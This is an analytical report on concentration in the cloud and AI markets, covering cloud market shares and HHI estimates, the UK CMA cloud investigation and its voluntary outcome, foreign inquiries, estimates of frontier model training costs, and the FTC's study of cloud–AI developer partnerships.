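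The true figure was probably a little below the threshold. The smaller companies would have to contribute 147 points to reach it, and they can't if none of them has more than 4 percent. Vipra and Myers West put Oracle at 5 percent, but the total would still fall just short. Rounding in the three main shares could move the result by about 65 points either way, so AI Now's table does not establish whether the worldwide cloud market was highly concentrated by the American standard.

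The top three providers have a larger share when the market is defined more narrowly. Synergy Research Group's *Q1 Cloud Spending Grows by Over $10 Billion from 2022* (2023) gives a total of $63.7 billion for the quarter, which includes infrastructure as a service (IaaS), platform as a service (PaaS) and hosted private cloud. IaaS is raw processing, storage and networking, PaaS adds tools for building and running applications, and hosted private cloud gives one customer its own machines. The top three had 65 percent of this combined market and 72 percent of public cloud, which excludes hosted private cloud. If their relative sizes were the same in public cloud, the squares of their shares alone would add up to about 2,030.

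Gartner (2024), another research firm, counted only IaaS. It put Amazon's 2023 market share at 39 percent, Microsoft's at 23, Google's at 8.2, Alibaba's at 7.9 and Huawei's at 4.3. The squares of those five shares add up to about 2,200, well above the threshold.

In the latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, Synergy gave Amazon 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, with no other company above 4 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). These shares imply an HHI between 1,293 and about 1,450, so on Synergy's broad definition the market is now clearly below the American threshold.

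Part of the fall since early 2023 occurred because Synergy reclassified some of Azure's revenue as software, which lowered Microsoft's share of cloud infrastructure, according to a footnote in *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024). *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported that the three leaders' combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. A year later, their shares added up to 61 percent. The leaders have kept roughly the same share of a market that grew from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter. The index fell in the last year mainly because their shares became more equal, with Amazon losing three points and Google gaining three.

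New companies are also appearing further down the list, including SpaceX with 3 percent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2 percent each. Anthropic's presence is odd because it is also a large customer of other companies on the list. If Synergy counts both what customers pay Anthropic and what Anthropic pays Amazon, some spending may be counted twice.

All these shares cover cloud services in general, including a retailer's website and a bank's database as well as OpenAI's training runs, and don't show how much of the total is AI. They also leave out computing power that companies keep for themselves, so Meta doesn't appear among the leading cloud companies despite having many AI chips. An AI developer would learn little from Synergy's ranking about who could rent it 50,000 chips.

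### The UK investigation

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began a market study of cloud services in October 2022. According to Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained*, Ofcom found evidence that customers had trouble switching providers or adding a second one. Amazon and Microsoft opposed any further inquiry, but in October 2023 Ofcom referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, for a full investigation.

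This kind of investigation examines whether features of a market harm competition. It can lead to remedies, but it doesn't decide whether any company broke the law. For the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, a group of four panel members, chaired by Kip Meek, used market research, held hearings and published working papers. The group published provisional findings in January 2025, took responses to them, and published its final decision on 31 July.

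In that decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the group concluded that competition was not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. The group treated IaaS and PaaS as separate markets, each covering the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA). Microsoft and Amazon each had 30 to 40 percent of IaaS. In PaaS, Microsoft had 20 to 30 percent and Amazon had 10 to 20 percent. Google had 5 to 10 percent of each market.

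The CMA publishes market shares as ranges to protect confidential figures, but the ranges are narrow enough to put bounds on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. In IaaS, two companies with at least 30 percent each contribute at least 1,800 points, and Google adds at least 25 more. IaaS is therefore above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, even at the bottom of every range. PaaS can't exceed 1,800, because no company outside the top three is larger than Google.

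| Market | Date | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cloud infrastructure, worldwide (Synergy Research Group) | Early 2023 | 32% | 23% | 10% | 1,653–1,978 |
| IaaS, worldwide (Gartner) | 2023 | 39% | 23% | 8.2% | About 2,200–2,270 |
| IaaS, UK and EEA (CMA) | 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | At least 1,825 |
| PaaS, UK and EEA (CMA) | 2024 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% | 525–1,800 |
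| All cloud infrastructure, worldwide (Synergy Research Group) | Late 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293–1,450 |

The UK case is stronger evidence than any of these indices because the CMA also looked for direct signs of market power. For years, Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns from their cloud businesses well above their cost of capital, the return investors require for funding them. In a competitive market, rivals should enter and drive such returns down, but this hadn't happened because data centres are so expensive to build and large providers have much lower average costs. High returns alone would be weak evidence of market power, since they can also come from a successful early investment, but they are persuasive alongside high barriers to entry and customers who rarely leave.

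The evidence on prices was more mixed, since some had risen and others had fallen. The CMA calculated that customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5 percent above the competitive level. It used the 5 percent figure as an illustration and did not estimate that prices were actually that far above it.

Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider each year. The CMA found obstacles to switching, although the low rate alone could also reflect satisfied customers. Cloud companies charge egress fees when a customer moves data to another provider. These fees most affect smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. Each cloud also has its own features and interfaces, so an application built for one may need considerable work before it runs on another. Staff who know one system may also not know the other. Large customers more often use several clouds, but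 they still tend to spend most with one.

The CMA objected to some practices that tie customers to a provider, but not to spending discounts or cloud credits. Many customers get discounts in return for promising to spend a set amount, and the CMA found that rivals could profitably compete with these offers. Smaller providers had complained that they couldn't match the credits that Microsoft, Amazon and Google give away. The CMA concluded that credits were not harming competition at the time, though they might if they became more valuable or covered more services.

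The CMA's most specific complaint was about Microsoft's software licences. Many businesses can't easily give up products such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database, which they can run on Azure or on a rival's cloud. For some of these products, the wholesale price that Amazon and Google pay Microsoft can be higher than the retail price that some cloud customers pay Microsoft directly. Customers who already have licences usually can't take them to AWS or Google's cloud. The CMA concluded that these practices made the two rivals weaker competitors. This is a good example of a company using its position in one market to gain an advantage in another, which is the sort of thing AI Now warns about, although the companies harmed here are Amazon and Google.

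AWS and Microsoft, the two leading companies, both rejected the CMA's conclusions. According to *U.K. Watchdog Doubles Down on AWS, Microsoft Competition Concerns*, Microsoft said the cloud market had "never been so dynamic and competitive" and pointed to record investment and rapid changes driven by AI. AWS called the proposed action unwarranted. Google's gains since then partly support Microsoft's reply, but fast growth is compatible with the CMA's findings, because companies can compete hard for new business while their existing customers can't easily switch providers. The CMA had also examined data on capacity and new customers, and expected the two companies to keep their positions.

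### AI developers and ordinary cloud customers

The CMA separately examined accelerated compute, meaning cloud servers with AI chips. It found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were all strong suppliers, partly through their partnerships with AI developers, and that other cloud providers were significantly weaker. But it concluded that AI had "yet to materially alter the competitive dynamics in cloud services". The few customers that used accelerated compute were mostly AI developers, and it was not a substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure. Selling access to AI models brought in a growing but still relatively small part of the three companies' revenue. Most customers gave AI little weight when choosing a cloud, though the CMA expected this to change.

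The CMA examined whether AI had changed competition in cloud services, while AI Now is mainly interested in whether the cloud companies' power shapes AI. AI could have hardly changed cloud competition even if every AI developer depended entirely on Microsoft, so the CMA's conclusion does not rebut AI Now.

Vipra and Myers West wrote that concentration encourages cloud providers to lock customers into their own services and lets dominant firms extract rents from small businesses. The CMA's findings on egress fees, technical barriers and profits support both claims, at least for the UK. Vipra and Myers West also argued that cloud companies offer AI laboratories deep discounts to gain market share. The CMA's conclusion on cloud credits suggests that, for cloud customers in general, such offers had not yet done much damage. This may not hold for AI laboratories, whose deals are much larger and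 often involve investment.

AI developers are also unusual customers. The evidence of lock-in comes mainly from businesses that have built ordinary software around one provider's databases and tools. OpenAI has several suppliers, so it can bargain over egress fees in a way that a medium-sized insurer can't, though a small AI start-up may be closer to the insurer. The figure of less than 1 percent should not be used to judge how hard it is for AI developers to leave a cloud, which would require a separate study.

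The CMA's adverse findings don't address another of Vipra and Myers West's claims, that AI start-ups choose a cloud partly out of fear that the provider's own models will outcompete them. Vipra and Myers West gave this as the reason some start-ups picked Oracle, which didn't compete with them, although it had reportedly considered developing its own language model. The findings also don't test the more ambitious claim that cloud companies decide what kind of AI gets built. The CMA had no reason to compare weak competition in cloud services with catastrophic risk, so its decision isn't evidence about which deserves more of a government's attention.

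### The March 2026 decision

Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations* points out that the panel could have imposed remedies itself. The panel instead recommended that the CMA's board investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft have strategic market status (SMS) in cloud services. SMS lets the CMA impose conduct rules on a company with entrenched power in a digital activity. The panel preferred this route because the CMA could adjust the rules as the market changed, and it thought the details would be hard to get right in advance.

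The board did not follow the recommendation. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, the CMA announced that it would rely on voluntary steps by the two companies to address egress fees and technical barriers, and would open an SMS investigation only into Microsoft's business software. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, described this as rejecting the panel's recommendation. The law firm Slaughter and May, in its *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* (2026), considered the cloud investigations on hold for now.

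Amazon and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch provider, for at least 180 days from when a customer decides to move at least one service. They also agreed to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once. New products would connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's, and both companies would have a clear process for requests to make their services work with others. The CMA also hoped that AI coding agents would reduce the engineering work involved in switching, "at least to a degree".

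These steps deal with real problems, but as Slaughter and May noted, they are not binding. The CMA wrote that their effect on customers' choice was not yet clear and that it wanted further steps. It had found no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, which was one reason for the new investigation.

Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, defended the package as a flexible way to get results quickly, with more action to follow from both companies. In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Meek called the decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", arguing that voluntary changes reduce the risk of a remedy with unintended consequences. Meek's support carries some weight because the board had passed over the tougher course recommended by the panel Meek chaired. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* (2026)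 was also favourable, though it called the settlement exceptional.

In IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*, Mark Boost, chief executive of Civo, a smaller British competitor, said that voluntary arrangements would have no real impact and objected that AWS had escaped an SMS investigation. The Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, complained that three and a half years had passed since Ofcom began its study. It also put Amazon and Microsoft's combined share of the UK market at 70 to 80 percent. The CMA's ranges for IaaS allow a combined share of anywhere from 60 to 80 percent, and its shares for PaaS are much lower.

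The critics have a good point about enforcement. If Amazon raises its egress fees again, the CMA's main recourse is to begin the SMS investigation it could have begun in March 2026. The threat of an investigation still has some influence, because both companies acted while they faced it.

The episode is also relevant to AI Now's claim that governments protect the largest companies. The CMA said that one factor in its decision was the government's instruction to use its powers to support economic growth. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* (2026), smaller providers had complained that the largest companies had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. Neither fact shows that lobbying changed the outcome. The same board also opened a case against Microsoft on the issue where the evidence of harm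 was most specific, which suggests that the regulator had not simply given in to pressure.

The CMA launched its Microsoft investigation on 14 May 2026 and proposed to designate the company on 16 October. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reported the CMA's concern that customers find it too difficult to switch. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reported that the designation would cover five digital activities. The CMA might then take further action in areas including cloud licensing and AI features. The page for the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), updated with the responses on 2 December, gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Designation would not itself change any licence terms, because the CMA would need a separate process to impose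 conduct rules.

The board had promised to review progress on cloud services after six months. In October 2026, it again concluded that Amazon and Microsoft could do more, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November, the board asked cloud developers for evidence about technical difficulties caused by identity and access management (the tools that control who may use which parts of a system) and Kubernetes (open-source software for running applications across many machines).

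### Inquiries outside the UK

Vipra and Myers West wrote in 2023 that regulators around the world were looking into concentration in the cloud. One of their headings made the stronger claim that enforcement agencies had "converged on cloud concentration as a significant problem". They supported the first statement with four inquiries at very different stages. The French competition authority had published a completed market study in June 2023. The Ofcom document was a consultation from the middle of its study, and the Dutch document, from May 2021, only announced the start of a study. The FTC had asked the public for comments in March 2023, which shows that it was interested in cloud computing but not that it had found a problem.

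The completed studies raised similar concerns. The Dutch authority finished its study in 2022, and Japan's Fair Trade Commission published one the same year. Both authorities were concerned about how hard it is for customers to switch providers. The French study covered egress fees, as the CMA later did, but treated cloud credits as the greater concern. Its emphasis on credits matters for AI start-ups, many of which begin on free credits from a large provider. None of these studies found that a company had broken the law.

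The European Commission opened three inquiries in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on large platforms it calls gatekeepers. As Slaughter and May explained, two of them concerned whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers even though neither met the law's usual thresholds for size, user numbers and market position. The Commission aimed to finish these within 12 months and allowed 18 for the third, on whether the law can deal effectively with unfair practices in cloud computing. Gatekeepers have six months to comply after designation. Because their duties are legally binding, designating both companies would go considerably further than the voluntary steps the CMA accepted.

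## Estimates of what it costs to train a frontier model

AI developers depend on large cloud companies mainly because training a competitive model takes more chips than most organisations can afford to buy. The strength of this claim depends partly on how much training costs. Developers rarely publish that figure, and most available numbers are outsiders' estimates. Two estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of 20 because they count different things.

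### AI Now's figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4

Vipra and Myers West estimated that the final training run of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost between $500,000 and $4.6 million. They thought that the final run of GPT-4, released in 2023, might have cost about $50 million, and that the whole model probably cost more than $100 million because OpenAI would also have needed compute for trial and error.

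The GPT-3 range comes from a 2023 blog post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm itself calculated $560,000 for a single run on Nvidia's A100 chips and attributed the wider range to unnamed "other estimates". The top of the range probably comes from the cloud provider Lambda, which suggested over $4.6 million when GPT-3 came out, according to Meyer (2024) in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*.

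The source for GPT-4's final run is much weaker. It is a public notebook on Google Colab, a service where anyone can write and share code. Vipra and Myers West don't name its author or explain its assumptions. They give no source for the $100 million, but *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the same figure and credits The Economist. Despite the weak sourcing, later and more careful estimates came out close to both numbers.

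### How outsiders calculate a cost

The usual calculation starts with the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. For the kind of model behind most chatbots, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model is trained on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

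The next step is to work out how long this would take. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves, at 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, the result for GPT-3 is:

chip-hours = 3.15 × 10²³ ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 700,000

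Renting the chips for $2 an hour would then cost $1.4 million. At 100 percent utilisation, the run would take 280,000 chip-hours and cost $560,000, which is a16z's figure. The firm acknowledged that nobody gets close to full utilisation in practice, so the bottom of AI Now's range is probably too low.

Outsiders often lack the facts to apply this method to newer models. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks about how many chips OpenAI used to train it and for how long. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "Speculative", meaning it could be wrong by a factor of about 31 in either direction. The research firm SemiAnalysis arrived at a similar estimate, but both may have relied on some of the same leaks.

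Analysts also have to choose a price for each chip-hour. For a developer that rents its chips, this is the rental price. A developer that owns them still has them after the run, so its cost is the value they lost in the meantime. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate this loss from how quickly newer chips offer more performance per dollar:

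cost ≈ starting value of one chip × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

Here 0.32 is roughly the fraction of its value that a chip loses in a year, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. A chip worth $20,000, including its share of the server and network, loses about $6,400 a year, or 73 cents an hour. The owner also pays for electricity. A customer who rents the same chip for $2 an hour covers both of these costs, plus the building and the cloud company's profit.

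### What GPT-4 cost

Cottier and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Stanford University, applied this method to 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten most compute-intensive models when it was released. The researchers also collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of hardware.

They found that the cost of a frontier model's final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used cloud rental prices instead, the growth rate was almost the same, at 2.5, but the costs were about twice as high on average. The data on Google's models were weaker because Google didn't sell its TPUs, so the researchers had to estimate what the chips cost to make. Without the models that relied on those estimates, costs grew by a factor of about three a year.

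GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the sample. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, an essay posted on an online forum in 2023, is a useful comparison because its author counted the full price of the hardware.

| What the estimate of GPT-4's cost includes | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hardware value and energy, final run | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run, from the public notebook | About $50 million | Vipra and Myers West |
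| Rental of the chips, final run | $63 million | SemiAnalysis, in *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
| Lost hardware value, experiments and final run | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Purchase of the hardware, plus staff and power while OpenAI developed the model | About $500 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

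The $90 million for GPT-4's hardware includes experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues assumed that these bring total compute to 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They also looked at staff costs for four models, including GPT-4. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost and research staff, including their equity, 29 to 49 percent. At those percentages, $90 million of hardware implies a total of roughly $140 to $190 million. AI Now was therefore probably right that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, although much of the cost beyond the final run was staff pay rather than trial-and-error computing.

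The purchase price is the most relevant figure for a newcomer that has to buy its own chips, but it overstates the cost of one model because the buyer can use the same chips for later models or to serve customers. One reader of the forum essay supposed that OpenAI had bought 25,000 A100s for $375 million and spent half of their useful life developing GPT-4, and argued that only half the price should count. The author replied that this was the choice they were least confident about. The rental figure, however, can understate how much money a newcomer needs. The author noted that a company with $60 million probably couldn't have rented the chips for just the three months or so of the final run, because cloud companies wanted multi-year commitments.

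Cottier and colleagues calculated that if costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. So far, the known runs have fallen short of this trend. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* shows that by July 2026 the most expensive known run had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4. Costs had therefore doubled each year, while growth of 2.4 times a year would have multiplied them by more than 18. However, the chart leaves out runs whose cost outsiders can't estimate, and Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025, so a developer may already have spent $1 billion on a run without disclosing it.

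### Recent runs and research budgets

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. This is among the best estimates for a single recent run. Epoch AI put the run at 246 million H100-hours, or about $2 per H100-hour, based partly on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up its training since Grok 3.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, using evidence that included satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It assumed that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low end of every range gives $130 million and the high end $1.2 billion, though all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Values near the middle give around $400 million.

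Final training runs now make up only a small part of a frontier developer's spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at different scales, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. This ten-to-one ratio is much higher than the maximum of four to one that Cottier and colleagues assumed for older models. The comparison is imperfect because a year's research also contributes to later models and to some that are never released.

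The $5 billion figure is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, it comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents also spread some research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. But these problems are too small to explain the gap between $5 billion and $500 million, so an estimate of the final run alone is a very poor guide to what it costs to stay at the frontier.

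Total compute budgets are still growing rapidly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These totals include the cost of answering users' requests, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's research spending in 2024.

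### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own cost calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
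| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustment of the model's behaviour | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported number of chip-hours is plausible. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves a lot of computation. Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached 2.9 × 10²⁴ with a different formula and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The paper estimated a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing.

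Other developers have reported similar numbers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss and about 6 million H200-hours for Apertus-70B, a model from Swiss public institutions. Meta used far more, 30.84 million H100-hours, to train Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges that Meta's model performs comparably to DeepSeek-V3 or worse, which suggests that DeepSeek's methods really were efficient.

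More importantly, the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and small test runs on the model's design and data, as DeepSeek stated. It also excludes salaries and the training of R1, another DeepSeek model. The last stage took only 5,000 chip-hours partly because DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from R1.

The $2 is an assumed rental price, not necessarily what DeepSeek paid. If each H800 server cost the $300,000 to $400,000 that customers were paying for eight H100s in 2023, the 256 servers in DeepSeek's cluster would have cost between $77 million and $102 million to buy. The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a company with the right chips and a finished recipe would spend on the final run, but starting a company like DeepSeek would cost much more.

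### AI Now's reply to DeepSeek

Nvidia's share price fell by nearly 17 percent in a day after DeepSeek announced in January 2025 that it had matched OpenAI's latest model with a fraction of the compute. The AI Now Institute argued that DeepSeek's result had not weakened the cloud companies. The savings applied to the final training run, while newer reasoning models also improved by using more compute each time they answered a question. Improving on the best existing models still took an extremely large amount of compute. AI Now also said many people believed DeepSeek had trained its model partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, in which case developing the cheaper model had depended on a more expensive one.

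AI Now's other argument, that cheaper AI leads to more use, relies on the Jevons paradox. If each answer takes a tenth of the compute, total use of compute doubles when people ask for 20 times as many answers, but halves when they ask for only five times as many. AI Now quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicting that use would "skyrocket", but Nadella had an interest in reassuring investors about Microsoft's spending on data centres.

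The prediction has held up well so far. AI Now reported that the big technology companies had spent more than $180 billion on data centres in 2024 and that four of them expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025. By May 2026, worldwide spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI reported that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year. If DeepSeek's methods had left the industry with more chips than it needed, we would expect that price to have fallen.

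This growth doesn't show that lower costs caused the extra demand. Models also got better, especially at programming and at doing long tasks on their own. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and many of its customers were probably paying for work that earlier models couldn't do at any price. The cause makes little difference to AI Now's conclusion about cloud companies, since they sell more compute either way. It matters more for predicting demand if models stopped improving, because efficiency alone might not keep demand growing.

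Later events also fit AI Now's claim about the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 88 times as many chip-hours to train Grok 4 as DeepSeek had used for V3 about half a year earlier. However, xAI's decision to use that many doesn't prove that a more efficient developer would have needed them.

### Why fixed costs can concentrate a market

High training costs can favour large companies even if none of them does anything to exclude rivals. A company has to pay for training before it serves its first customer, and the cost is the same however many customers it gets. Economists call this a fixed cost. The cost per customer is:

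average cost = fixed cost ÷ output + unit cost

Suppose that a model costs $100 million to train and $10 a year to run for each subscriber. A company with 10 million subscribers has an average cost of $20 per subscriber, while a newcomer with 1 million has an average cost of $110. At a price of $30, the large company makes a profit and the newcomer loses $80 on each subscriber. If training cost only $10 million, their average costs would be $11 and $20, and both could make money at the same price.

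Vipra and Korinek expect the frontier to tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could, because frontier models are expensive to train and cheap to run. The same model can also plan holidays and check computer code, so a company that has paid for it can enter new lines of business at little extra cost. Newcomers can no longer learn as much from the leaders, who have become more secretive about their methods.

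By 2023, Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI, but Vipra and Korinek thought that costs on this scale would not deter entry for long. They expected the serious barrier to come with larger and more capable models. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where more engineers have the necessary skills and open models are available.

OpenAI's finances in 2024 partly support the argument. It spent $5 billion on research and training compute, more than its revenue of about $3.7 billion, so its fixed costs were very high. These costs also recur, because a developer that stops training new models soon falls behind. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference, about half of its revenue. Serving more customers therefore adds substantial costs, unlike selling more copies of ordinary software, which costs almost nothing. Being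 large is less of an advantage when inference costs are higher relative to training costs.

The number of companies that can survive also depends on the size of the market. In the invented example, each subscriber who pays $30 contributes $20 towards the cost of training, so a company needs 5 million subscribers to break even. A market of 20 million subscribers can support four such companies, and a market of 200 million can support 40. Rising training costs reduce the number of survivors only if costs grow faster than the market.

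Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, much faster than the cost of a training run has historically grown. This is some evidence that demand could support several frontier developers for now, although one company's growth can come at its rivals' expense. A single producer might still cost the least overall, because each additional developer repeats much of the same work, but customers would lose the benefit of competition. A developer whose costs exceed its revenue needs investors to cover the difference, and some of the largest investors are also its cloud providers.

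### The cost of leading and the cost of catching up

Matching an older model has become cheaper, even though training the best model now costs more. About two years after GPT-4's final training run, DeepSeek trained V3 for about an eleventh of SemiAnalysis's estimate of the rental cost of that run. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-4.

By then, chips had become better value and training methods had improved. A follower can also avoid many of the leader's mistakes. Epoch AI points out that if 90 percent of a frontier developer's research compute goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer could get similar results for a fraction of the original cost.

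As data centres grow, older training runs take up a smaller share of their capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete that many in a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok 3, in February 2025. If current trends continue, about 30 models will have passed that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

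This weakens Vipra and Myers West's 2023 claim for AI Now that anyone who wanted to compete in large-scale AI would have to build larger models than the current best. That may be true for a company that wants to lead, but DeepSeek became a serious competitor with about a sixth of the training operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Cheaper and open models can win customers without matching the newest frontier model on every task.

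Followers still need access to chips, however cheap the training run becomes. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's obstacle was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem. DeepSeek could reduce the chip-hours it needed, but it still trained V3 on Nvidia's hardware.

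## Investment contracts that return money to the cloud provider

An AI developer that can't pay for all the computing it needs can instead offer a cloud company a stake in its business. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West described cloud companies giving AI start-ups discounts and credits in exchange for equity or exclusivity. The contracts were secret, so outsiders had to work out the terms from press releases and news reports.

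A start-up can leave a cloud provider when its free credits run out, although by then it may have built its software around the provider's tools. A cloud commitment, by contrast, is a contract to spend a set amount with one provider, so a developer that leaves early pays for computing it doesn't use. The largest AI deals rely mainly on commitments.

### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements and related internal documents. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, the staff report the FTC published in January 2025, is the best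 evidence on these deals because the staff had read the contracts.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment linked to the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the other findings because staff took them from news reports and company announcements. If the amounts are right, Anthropic promised to spend as much on Amazon's cloud as Amazon had first invested, and more on Google's cloud than Google had invested in total. Anthropic reportedly had five years to spend the $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, and some of that money could come from customers or other investors.

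Each cloud company acquired a large financial interest in its partner. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's profits up to a reported limit of $92 billion. The cloud companies also received a share of the developers' revenue. At least some of the five companies recognised that a cloud company might buy its partner outright, though others were less keen on this.

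The cloud companies had varying rights to influence the developers. At least one contract let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

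In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as the ones it sold directly, so it couldn't attract customers to its own service with newer or better models. This is some of the clearest evidence for AI Now's claim that cloud companies have power over developers, but it concerns how a developer sells its models. Staff did not report a cloud company telling a developer what to research.

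FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the five companies saw the investments and the cloud contracts as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the two. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

The developers got computing power at a discount, and some discounts were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. Staff couldn't tell whether other large customers had privately negotiated equally good prices. Google advertised about 56 percent off some GPU services for customers who signed up for three years, so a low price in return for a long commitment is not in itself special treatment.

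Large discounts can hurt other developers when chips are scarce. An employee of one cloud company complained that a few big customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs and hoarding them. In 2023, one of the companies wrote that it was unable to serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but couldn't sign long contracts. This is good evidence that small developers had trouble getting chips that year, but staff did not establish whether the problem continued.

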